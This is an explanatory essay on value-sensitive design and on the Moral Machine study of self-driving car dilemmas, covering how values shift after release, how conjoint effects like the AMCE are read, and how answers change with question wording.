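Gammon and colleagues also criticise VSD for rarely counting animals as stakeholders. In the case of the laying hens, animal welfare was the value at stake, but the discussion was among farmers and campaigners. One suggestion is to write "non-human personas", profiles that represent a species in design discussions. A person still has to write the profile, so it can represent the hens' interests only as well as that person understands them.

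### Uses that nobody planned

Designers have to guess how people will use a product, and they often guess wrong. This is especially a problem for VSD because it asks teams to specify values as early as possible and work from them towards technical features. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, add that many technologies have no clear beginning, because they develop out of things already in use.

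Their example is software that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioids. The risk score draws on medical history, but also on facts such as a criminal record or an experience of sexual assault. The software grew out of simpler systems for tracking patients' data, so it had no starting point at which a team could have asked what values a risk score should serve.

The score can affect whether a doctor believes a patient. Suppose a woman with a high score truthfully says that she takes few opioids, and her doctor trusts the software instead. Pozzi and Tacq call this an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging someone as a source of knowledge. A VSD team working on the old record-keeping system would probably have thought of patients' privacy, but it would have needed unusual foresight to worry about whether doctors would believe them.

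One reply is to help designers look further ahead. Friedman and her colleagues developed the Envisioning Cards, a set of 32 prompts about stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology might spread. Gammon and colleagues try two of them on the plaza display. With "The Long Now", designers sketch how people will interact with a technology at five-year intervals. With "Choosing Not to Use", they consider people who decide to do without it, which exposes a problem because someone walking past the fountain can't opt out.

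Such prompts can help a team consider more possibilities, but they don't ensure that its predictions are correct. Gammon and colleagues think people would probably respond differently to the plaza camera today, because doorbell cameras have spread and data regulations have become stricter. A team in the early 2000s could have predicted more cameras, but would have found it much harder to predict whether people would get used to them or resent them.

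A better reply is to continue the work after release. Pozzi and Tacq describe a version of VSD that De Reuver, Van Wynsberghe, Janssen and Van de Poel proposed in 2020 for digital platforms. It adds a fourth activity, "reflexivity", to the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. The people responsible for a platform regularly ask whether its uses still support the intended values and whether new ethical problems have appeared. If the intended values need to change, the three investigations start again.

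De Reuver and his co-authors give this duty to the company that provides the platform. Pozzi and Tacq agree with the principle but point out that it offers little practical help when the company doesn't do its duty. They want people with no formal control over a technology, such as patient activists, to be able to use VSD's tools too.

Their model for this is Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers have no right to a minimum wage or the other benefits of an ordinary job. Turkopticon adds their reviews to the site's interface to help others decide whether to accept a task, and it puts workers in touch with one another. It shows that outsiders can improve a system that its owner has left alone, but they may not be able to change much, since better information about tasks doesn't entitle anyone to a minimum wage.

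Together, these replies amount to accepting the objection. A team that has to keep revisiting its values after release can't have settled them in advance, and De Reuver and his co-authors don't claim otherwise.

### Systems that change after release

A product that uses machine learning can change its behaviour even if people keep using it in the same way. Suppose the Wikipedia recruitment tool from the earlier study had kept learning from the organisers' invitations. If the organisers came to prefer experienced editors, the tool could learn to recommend fewer beginners. The organisers would then invite fewer beginners, and the tool would learn to recommend even fewer, without anyone having decided to stop welcoming newcomers.

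Jason Millar and Dave Miller, who wrote the workshop's challenge on algorithms, accept that this is a serious problem. They say in Friedman and colleagues' paper that machine learning can weaken the link between designers and what their technology does, because such systems may be unpredictable by design. They add that software upgrades can rapidly change a system's behavior, and that algorithms may act too fast for people to monitor.

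Millar and Miller nevertheless call VSD "uniquely positioned" to help, because designers who use it consider stakeholders and value tensions. This is the least convincing reply in the paper. A designer can know whom an algorithm affects without knowing how to keep its behaviour in line with the values she specified. Millar and Miller list the need for methods to evaluate such systems among their open questions. They also ask whether designers should treat algorithms as stakeholders and balance the algorithms' values against people's, which would do little to help a beginner whom the tool no longer recommends.

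The more promising answer is to extend VSD over a system's whole life. Van de Poel and De Reuver's team contributed a reflexivity step, which they proposed for platforms but which also suits learning systems because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the change. Van de Poel and Umbrello contributed a distinction between values that a design should promote and values that it should respect. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) adapted this distinction for a set of design cards.

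The distinction could also guide the checks on a learning system. The Wikipedia tool should promote finding active new members, so its operators could track whether recruitment is improving. It should respect the protection of beginners, so the operators could also set a minimum share of beginners among its recommendations. If the share fell below that minimum, they would suspend the tool until they understood why.

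But people's values can change while the system stays the same. Grünloh, Jacobs and Van de Poel give the example of sustainability, which has become more important as people have grown more aware of climate change. A company that only checked the limits it had set at launch would miss such a change, so it would also have to ask people again. It would have to keep paying for this cycle as long as the product was in use. Somebody would also need the authority to switch the product off.

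### Working with one value at a time

It is hard to say whether these extensions lead to better products, because researchers have rarely tested VSD against other approaches. Friedman and Pieter Vermaas admit in the grand-challenges paper that the early projects, including the one on cookies, were meant to show that designers could bring values into technical work at all. They call for a collection of cases that includes failures, since design researchers usually collect only successes. They also suggest testing whether stakeholders find the results of VSD more acceptable than those of standard design.

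A recent study of designers shows how a conflict between values can go unnoticed, though it does not provide that test. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 designers with two to 24 years of experience. Four had worked professionally on AI products, and the rest had designed AI in personal or academic projects. In individual video sessions, each designer had 20 minutes to imagine an AI technology that might help designers three years in the future. They thought aloud as they worked and could use tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for ideas. The researchers then interviewed each designer for about 45 minutes.

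Each participant first chose one value to build the product around from a list of ten: accountability, autonomy, creativity, efficiency, growth, identity, ownership, privacy, sustainability and trust. Most chose efficiency, which is not among Friedman's thirteen values. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues suspect that the designers' usual tools had influenced them, because AI systems readily produce ideas for saving time. Designers who chose values such as creativity or sustainability had to rephrase their requests and reject the AI's suggestions more often.

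The sketches contained conflicts that the designers had not raised during the task and hardly mentioned in the interviews. One participant chose sustainability and designed a system that would assess products and recommend greener materials. Such a system would typically need continuous data collection and retraining, and the computing involved could work against sustainability. Another chose autonomy and drew a tool that automatically checks whether parts of a design meet an organisation's standards, but the sketch included no way for a user to override it. A third designed an efficient system for moving work between devices, but the sketch showed no point at which a person would check the result.

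Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues conclude that focusing on one value helped the designers concentrate but hid its conflicts with other values. They don't say that the designers were unable to see these conflicts. They also stress that the exercise was not a full VSD process, which would have involved stakeholders and several competing values. They had limited each designer to one value to keep the task manageable.

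The evidence is weaker still because no comparison group worked with several values. The designers also had only twenty minutes, and with more time they might well have added an override button. The study is best read as a warning against picking a single value for a product, as these designers did, because busy teams are likely to take the same shortcut. Full VSD should guard against this because it considers tensions between values, but the study didn't test whether it does.

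In the interviews, designers were also often better at noticing that something was wrong than at describing what would be right. One felt that the AI's suggestions gave users "the appearance of choice without real agency", but couldn't explain exactly why. The Leiden workshop had included a challenge on emotions, which criticized VSD researchers for usually discussing values in rational terms. A team that records only the values people can name would miss this kind of unease. But a feeling that something is wrong still needs checking, since the residents with the camera had feelings about strangers too.

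### Starting from a list or from people

The same research group at the University of Washington also made a toolkit for comparing values. It has 24 cards, 14 for values a product should enable and 10 for values it should safeguard, and a guide to what AI can do. It also has a map on which designers assign a value to each of two axes and see where their idea falls.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues first showed videos of an early version, without the map, to 30 designers. On average, the designers rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 and their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. That version asked users to score each value on a slider. Twenty-one of the designers questioned the numbers, one of them wondering how a 5 on trust differed from a 6, and the team removed the sliders.

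Twelve other designers then used the revised toolkit for about 45 minutes to plan an AI product for either students under pressure or isolated city residents. One was sketching an AI that would detect stress and suggest breaks. After placing "autonomy" next to "creativity support", the designer began to see the feature as taking choices away from students, and restructured the whole idea. Another had planned a personalised neighbourhood feed for each resident. The map led this designer to ask whether people who all see different neighbourhoods are really living together, and to add a shared feed that no algorithm would adjust.

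These examples suggest that comparing values can reveal conflicts that the single-value exercise hid. Designers who looked at the harm cards in the first ten minutes made more substantial changes to their ideas, 3.26 on average against 1.84 for the others. But the groups were tiny, and if the designers chose when to look at the cards, those who looked early may have been more willing to change their minds anyway. Everyone used the toolkit, so we don't know how many would have spotted the problems without it. The first author also conducted and analysed the interviews.

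In both studies, the designers started from a list. For the single-value exercise, the researchers drew the ten values from Friedman's work and their own analysis of who might be affected, then adjusted them after trials with designers. For the cards, they combined VSD's usual values with others from research on AI ethics and harm, and refined the selection with researchers and designers. Two studies from one laboratory can't tell us what most AI companies do, but they show that even researchers who know VSD well may begin with a list when they want something designers can use in an afternoon.

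Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues acknowledge this compromise and say that the toolkit is no substitute for full VSD research. It can help a designer notice a conflict between two values on the cards, but it can't supply a value missing from them. The designer of the stress detector had no students to consult when deciding whether the system or the student should choose when to take a break.

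## What did the Moral Machine measure?

Before the Moral Machine opened, three of the researchers who planned it ran much smaller surveys. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that people approved of self-driving cars that would kill their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in cars that protected passengers no matter what. *Science* published the study in 2016.

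The team ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, paying American participants 25 cents each. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save one pedestrian, but rose with the number of people it would save.

In the third survey, participants imagined sharing the car with someone, in some cases a member of their family. They rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the morality scale, even when one was a relative. They also rated, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among different algorithms. An algorithm that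 would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is tempted to get one that puts its passengers first. Governments often use laws to solve such problems, such as requiring vaccinations before a child starts school. Participants mostly opposed a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The law could therefore increase deaths if it kept people in ordinary cars that crash more often. That conclusion relies on what people said about a product they couldn't yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn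 that early attitudes to a new public issue may not last.

The Moral Machine covered only half of this conflict. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" but didn't have to say whether they would buy the car or ride in it. The results therefore show what people approve of as onlookers, which in the earlier surveys was a poor guide to what they wanted for themselves.

The new project set out to cover more factors. Awad and colleagues explain that a typical survey tests one preference, or a simple combination of two or three. Combining a dozen produces millions of possible scenarios, and no conventional survey could recruit enough people to cover them, so the team built a website that people would want to play with and share with their friends.

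### Thirteen crashes

Each session presented 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one picture showed what would happen if the car stayed on course, and another showed what would happen if it swerved. In each outcome, one group of characters died and the other survived. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and they could play as many sessions as they liked.

Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

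The researchers wanted to measure the influence of nine factors. Five are personal features of those in the crash: species, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other four are structural features of the situation: how many characters are at risk, whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In each session, two dilemmas focused on each personal feature and two on the number of characters. The other three structural features varied at random in all twelve. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

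In the Moral Machine's results, "young" means "younger" because of how the program built its dilemmas about age. It drew pairs such as a boy and a man, a man and an elderly man, or a girl and an elderly woman, and put the younger member of each pair on the same side, so that the two groups matched in size and gender. Some of these dilemmas therefore set ordinary adults against elderly people.

For a dilemma about numbers, the program made two identical groups and added characters to one of them. The added characters could be anyone on the list, including pets. Such dilemmas can show whether people would save a man and a woman rather than a man alone, but only the random dilemma could make them choose between two elderly men and one girl.

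Everyone in the group the visitor did not spare was certain to die. The site had symbols for injuries and unknown outcomes only in a separate mode where visitors designed their own scenarios. Visitors also could not ask for equal treatment.

At the end of a session, visitors saw which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share this summary with friends, which presumably helped the site spread. Seeing the summary might also have influenced their choices in the next session, so Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only each visitor's first complete session. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same.

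From 23 June 2016 to 20 December 2017, the site collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

### What 0.49 means

The team analysed the answers using conjoint analysis, a statistical method that infers how much each feature matters to people from their choices between options that differ in several features. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto developed this version for political science. In *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014), they tested it on voters' decisions and on attitudes to immigrants.

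The method produces an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each feature. In the Moral Machine, this is the average change in a group's chance of being spared when one feature changes, taken over all combinations of the others. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Σₓ p(x) × [P(spared | younger, x) − P(spared | older, x)]

Here x stands for one combination of everything else in the dilemma. For example, the group might be crossing on a red light, and the car will hit them unless it swerves. The part in square brackets is how much being younger changes the group's chance of being spared in that situation. The AMCE is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by a weight, p(x). The weights add up to 1.

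The AMCE for age, which is the younger group's chance of being spared minus the older group's, was 0.49. In every age dilemma, a younger group faced an older one and exactly one of them survived, so the two chances add up to 1. If the younger group's chance is P, the AMCE is P − (1 − P), or 2P − 1. Setting this equal to 0.49 gives a P of 0.745, so visitors spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these choices and the older group in about 25.5%. The AMCE does not measure the share of people who favour the young, or how much more they value a young life.

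The figure also depends on which groups the researchers paired. Awad and colleagues point out that the effects of most personal features would have halved if they had included dilemmas in which both groups were of the same kind, and given these equal weight. This would have happened without any change in people's opinions, because in half of the choices the two groups would not have differed in the relevant feature.

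### Strong and weak preferences

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The other preferences, from strongest to weakest, were for people crossing legally over jaywalkers, higher status over lower, the fit over the large, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. The last had an AMCE of only 0.06, so visitors chose to keep the car on course 53% of the time. In their accepted manuscript, Awad and colleagues say that the two weakest preferences seem too weak to be fully relevant to policy. The published article omits this.

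Some of the labels are broader than the comparisons behind them. For "status", the researchers left out the doctors, criminals and pregnant women to focus on executives and homeless people. This makes the result easier to interpret, but we can't assume that visitors would have favoured, say, a teacher over a waiter.

The researchers also estimated each character's chance of being spared when alone, compared with that of an ordinary man or woman. A girl's chance was 0.15 higher and a cat's was 0.16 lower. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman had the highest chances. The criminal ranked below the dog, so even the strong preference for humans over pets, the least controversial of the nine, did not extend equally to every human.

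Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for instance, although women did so more strongly. Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't need to worry much about differences between individuals. The evidence for this is weaker for age, because the "older" respondents were just the oldest quarter of a sample in which most people were in their twenties or thirties. Few respondents may have been as old as the elderly characters they were judging.

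### What the average hides

Two groups can have the same AMCE and still disagree about what a car should do. Suppose people in two towns play the game and produce the following results. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the younger group crosses legally in half of the dilemmas and jaywalks in the other half.

| Invented results | Young spared when crossing legally | Young spared when jaywalking | Average | AMCE for age |
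|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Second town | 95% | 54% | 74.5% | 0.49 |

In the first town, people favour the young to the same degree whether or not the young are crossing legally. In the second, they nearly always spare young people who cross legally but are almost evenly divided about young jaywalkers. An engineer who saw only the AMCEs would conclude that the towns agreed. A car that always spared the young would go against about a quarter of the answers in the first town and nearly half of the answers about young jaywalkers in the second.

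The second town's AMCE also depends on how common each case is in the experiment. If the young were jaywalking in four dilemmas out of five, the town would spare them 62.2% of the time on average, and the AMCE would fall to about 0.24, even though nobody's views had changed. In the actual experiment, dilemmas without crossing signals came up more often than dilemmas with them, so the researchers weighted legal crossing, illegal crossing and no signals equally. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but they aren't based on how often people jaywalk on real roads.

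The researchers did look for patterns of this kind. Their supplement gives separate effects for legal crossing, illegal crossing and crossings without signals, and separates passengers from pedestrians and staying from swerving. Anyone with the data can therefore check whether the real respondents resemble the first town or the second, but only for features that the site varied. If some visitors would have changed their minds on learning that the jaywalker was running from an attacker, further analysis of the 39.61 million answers could not reveal it.

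### Averages and majorities

An AMCE also does not necessarily show what most people prefer. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) summarises an argument by Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik that an AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, so a minority with strong views can outweigh a majority with mild ones.

Their example has five voters and four candidates. Three voters rank them in this order: male Republican, female Republican, male Democrat, female Democrat. The other two rank them in this order: female Democrat, female Republican, male Democrat, male Republican. Between candidates of the same party, the first three voters always choose the man, so men have a majority of three to two.

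Each voter now decides the four possible contests between a man and a woman. The first three voters prefer men but care more about party, so each picks the man in three contests but chooses the female Republican over the male Democrat. The other two care most about gender and pick the woman every time. Women therefore win 11 of the 20 choices, and the AMCE is 0.10 in favour of women, although most voters prefer men.

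This problem probably doesn't affect the strong preferences in the Moral Machine. Visitors spared the younger group in 74.5% of the age dilemmas. If everyone answered equally often, most visitors could have favoured the old only if they did so very slightly and almost everyone else always chose the young, which is possible but implausible.

The weak preferences are harder to interpret. An AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course could mean that nearly everyone slightly preferred it, or that 6% of visitors always kept the car on course and the other 94% ignored whether it swerved. Awad and colleagues mention "let the car always go onward" as a simple rule that some respondents might have followed. A policymaker can't tell from the average alone whether the public has a mild preference or a small group holds a firm principle.

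### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, the researchers calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. These countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. The researchers then standardised each AMCE by subtracting its average across countries and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a factor on which countries varied widely wouldn't dominate the comparison.

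Next they used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters, until all the countries are in one tree. Near the top, the tree divides into three large branches.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France, and some places with French influence. These names describe the groups only loosely. When the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters instead of three, France shared one with Hungary and Mongolia.

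The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were both strongest in the Southern cluster and weakest in the Eastern. The Southern countries also had a strong preference for women and for the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for people who crossed legally.

Standardised scores can make these contrasts look larger than they are. Awad and colleagues plot the original values in the supplement, where the AMCEs for age run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 across countries. Respondents therefore spared the younger group about 70% of the time where this preference was weakest and about 80% of the time where it was strongest. The countries shared the preference but held it to different degrees, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to give cars a single set of weights, but much less of a problem for someone looking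 for broad principles that few countries would reject.

The researchers then compared the countries' answers with other facts about them, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare higher-status characters (0.41, across 98 countries). Those in countries with a stronger rule of law more strongly preferred to spare people crossing legally over jaywalkers (0.30, across 122 countries). The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, according to the World Values Survey, the more its answers differed from American ones (0.49, across 72 countries).

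These are moderate correlations, and Awad and colleagues don't claim to have found their causes. The researchers suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalking because they see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it. For inequality, they suggest that people who encounter it regularly may absorb it into their moral preferences, or that a society's attitude to equality may shape both its economy and its people's answers.

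The team also treats the correlations as evidence that the data are reliable. This is partly right, since random clicking wouldn't have produced them. But the young men who found the site could differ between countries in the same way that the countries themselves differ, even if they weren't typical of the people around them.

### The limits the researchers state

The sample was unrepresentative, as Rahwan warned, because people chose whether to take part. Awad and colleagues report that most respondents were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Among those who gave their details, 27% were women.

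The researchers tested how much the imbalance mattered for the United States. They divided the American respondents by age, gender, income and education, compared the size of each group with census data, and gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Every effect except the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers kept its direction and rank. The researchers concede that this method assumes, for example, that older women who visited the site think like older women who didn't. They did not repeat the test for the other 129 countries.

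"The Moral Machine Experiment" also argues that its sample is close to the "tech-savvy population" likely to use driverless cars first. This is not a good defence, because the cars also put people outside them at risk. In the terms of Value Sensitive Design, it gives direct stakeholders priority over indirect ones, such as an elderly pedestrian who has never heard of the website and will never own such a car.

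A second limit is that the scenarios contained no uncertainty. Respondents knew for certain who would die, and that one character was a doctor and another a criminal. The team calls these assumptions technologically unrealistic but says they kept the project manageable. Adding even two levels of risk for each group would have multiplied the number of possible dilemmas, already about 26 million without the random ones.

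The characters were also strangers to the respondents. The published article defends this by saying that the team's earlier work found no strong effect of relationships on moral preferences. The accepted manuscript adds that the earlier work covered only Americans. People in those surveys judged it less moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save others when they imagined a relative inside, although they still approved on balance. They were especially reluctant to buy such a car when they pictured their family in it, so relationships may matter more to what people will accept than to what they consider right.

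The manuscript includes another limit that the published article leaves out. Respondents gave their opinions before driverless cars were common and before any had faced such dilemmas on the road. Awad and colleagues say that people may change their minds once a car has made such a choice and there is an identifiable victim. They offer the Moral Machine's results as a baseline for measuring any change.

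## Do people give the same answers when the question is asked differently?

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore a person's age or gender. In 2019 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested what people would say if they had that option.

For their first study, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people online, half in the United States and half in Britain. They tried to match each country's mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups, though older people remained slightly under-represented. After excluding everyone who failed an attention check, they had 2,352 participants, who answered one question about each of the Moral Machine's factors except species. Of these, 1,129 were randomly given only two options, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should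 treat the lives of both groups equally.

The people with two options gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine. For instance, 87.7% chose to save women over men. But 97.9% of the people with three options wanted the car to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was their most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

The two results on gender are compatible. People who must choose between saving a man and saving a woman will save the woman even if they only slightly prefer to, and their answers will look the same as those of people with a firm conviction. If they can say instead that gender shouldn't count, a slight preference won't stop them from saying so. The forced question shows which way people lean when the victims differ in nothing else, but not whether they want a car to act on that preference.

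Bigman and Gray give the example of race, which the MIT team left out of the Moral Machine. If visitors had been made to choose between Black and white people, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people wanted to share the road with racist cars. The same inference seems no safer for gender or social status.

### The missing word "kill"

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), published alongside the criticism, the MIT team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) objects to the wording of the third option. The first two options described the car as killing somebody. The third mentioned only equal treatment, although a car that treats children and elderly people equally will still kill some of them. The researchers suggest that the same policy sounds less attractive when the car is described as one that would "indiscriminately kill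 children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering anyone's personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

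Awad and colleagues point out that on four of the eight questions, support for the equal option was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study (the published version of their reply misprints this range). Some of the drop may come from who took part, because the second study used a different pool of people, all Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The wording probably explains some of it too. A shift of that size can change the most common answer when opinion is fairly close, as happened with lawfulness.

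In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One made its life-and-death decisions only by structural features, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also considered personal features. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This question avoids the problem of the missing word, since both cars decide who dies, but its flaw is that it groups all the personal features together. A participant who wanted cars to favour children but was appalled by ranking people by status had to accept or reject the two together. Participants also couldn't keep both cars off the road, so this was another forced choice.

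### Half a million sliders

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, they say, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because visitors could again have been split in a way the average doesn't show. Suppose half the visitors ignored age, and so spared the younger group about half the time, while the other half always spared the young. If everyone answered equally often, the overall figure would be 75%, almost exactly what the Moral Machine recorded. The real split was surely less extreme, but more than a million people could have wanted cars to ignore age and the average would still have shown a preference for the young.

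The team's better evidence came from a part of the website it had not written about before. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions, and those who did saw nine sliders, one for each factor. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who wanted the car to favour neither could set the slider to the middle. This removed the problem of loaded wording, because the midpoint had no description. In total, 585,531 people moved at least one slider.

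On the sliders, visitors expressed clear preferences for humans over pets, for saving more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally. Equality was the most common answer for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course against swerving, where the crash choices had shown only weak preferences. The sliders and the crash choices clearly disagreed only on social status. Visitors had tended to spare higher-status characters in the crashes, but they usually set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the crash choices had revealed an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. On status, they therefore concede Bigman and Gray's main point. The two teams hardly disagree on gender and fitness, since equality was the most common answer by either method.

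The sliders have a serious weakness, though. The program set each one's starting position at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices she had just made. Someone who had repeatedly spared the young, perhaps only because she had to spare somebody, would have found the age slider already set towards the baby. People tend to stay too close to a starting point they are given, a bias psychologists call anchoring.

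Many visitors also left some sliders alone. Only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved the least-used slider. For everyone else, the "explicit preference" in the full results for that slider was the program's own estimate, which they may have agreed with or may not have bothered to change.

Awad and colleagues therefore also analysed each slider using only responses from people who had moved it, and found a similar pattern. This is a better test, but people who move a slider may still not move it far enough to reflect their view. The test also leaves out anyone who was content to leave a slider that started in the middle, so it could underestimate support for equality.

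Anchoring can't explain all the slider results. On status, many visitors evidently moved the slider away from where the program had set it, and the preference for saving more people also appeared in Bigman and Gray's surveys, which had no sliders. Anchoring may explain the result on age, where the slider answers matched the crash choices but not the surveys. Starting each slider at a random position would have shown how much the starting point mattered.

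### What does equal treatment tell a car to do?

Bigman later found his own third option too vague. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that most people who ask for equality want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for hitting a person but doesn't determine whom to hit.

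If a woman is standing in the car's path, and the car can save her only by swerving into a man, then always staying on course and choosing at random both ignore gender. But only choosing at random gives the two people an equal chance of survival. A car that always stays on course kills the woman because of where she happens to be standing.

Paulo and his co-authors asked 102 people about three pairs of victims: a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Each participant saw every pair three times, each time with a different impartial option: the car could take no action, choose at random, or alternate between killing one kind of person and the other. Participants chose inaction in 76% of the cases where it was offered, random choice in 67% and alternation in 61%.

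The kind of victim mattered more. Participants took the impartial option in 90% of the questions about gender and 74% of those about status, but in only 41% of those about age. In the rest, they preferred to save the child. Paulo and colleagues also give the corresponding figures from Bigman and Gray's two surveys, so readers can compare three ways of asking about age.

| Option that ignores age | Share choosing it |
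|---|---|
| Treat children and elderly people equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 61.1% |
| Take no action, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% |

Support fell when the options included more detail about what the car would do. Many people may like the idea of equality until they see what it involves. But some participants may have accepted impartiality and rejected the procedure, since a car that keeps count of whether it is a child's turn to die is a grotesque idea. The sample was also small, and participants were told to look carefully for differences between the options, which could have exaggerated the effect of those differences. The 41% figure is therefore a good reason to doubt the 77% figure, but it isn't a reliable estimate of public opinion either.

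### When nobody knows who will be hit

All these surveys kept the Moral Machine's assumption that the car knows exactly who will die. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) dropped this assumption in two experiments with 1,638 participants. In the first, a self-driving car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either action could lead to a collision with another road user. In some cases participants knew how likely each collision was, and in others the likelihood was unknown.

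Participants' answers changed considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, and varied less when they didn't. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss, which is the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the car has a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 40% chance of hitting a cyclist equally hard if it swerves. Swerving has the lower expected loss, but people may still think the car should brake and stay in its lane.

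In the second experiment, participants judged a car that had already hit somebody. Knowing the outcome affected their opinion of staying in the lane less than their opinion of swerving.

Staying on course was the weakest of the nine preferences in the Moral Machine. It may matter more to people when the outcome is uncertain, but the brakes could also explain the difference. The Moral Machine's car had no working brakes, whereas the car in Meder's experiment could try to stop, which is a good reason to stay in the lane. Braking can't be the whole explanation, because Paulo's participants also preferred inaction to the other impartial rules even though the brakes in their scenarios had failed.

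Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, asked whether self-driving cars should minimise the probability of an accident or balance its probability against its severity. According to Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, participants chose how much distance a self-driving car should keep from the vehicles on its left and right. A collision was unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and the total risk was lowest in the middle of the lane. The researchers varied the number of passengers in the neighbouring cars and sometimes replaced a car with a bicycle. Moving away from a full car and towards one with only a driver would make a collision more likely but could reduce the expected number of deaths.

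Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, studied such choices among nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Most participants considered how severe an accident would be instead of only minimising its likelihood, and answers were very similar across countries. This could be consistent with the Moral Machine's three clusters, because those differed most over traits such as age and status, while a choice of distance depends mainly on how many people are at risk and what they are travelling in.

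### When the harm is real

People in the MIT team's earlier surveys approved of cars they didn't want to buy, so there was already reason to doubt that moral judgments predict behaviour. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested this in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* with a dilemma they could stage in a laboratory. Students at Ghent University came in one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, but the students learned this only afterwards.

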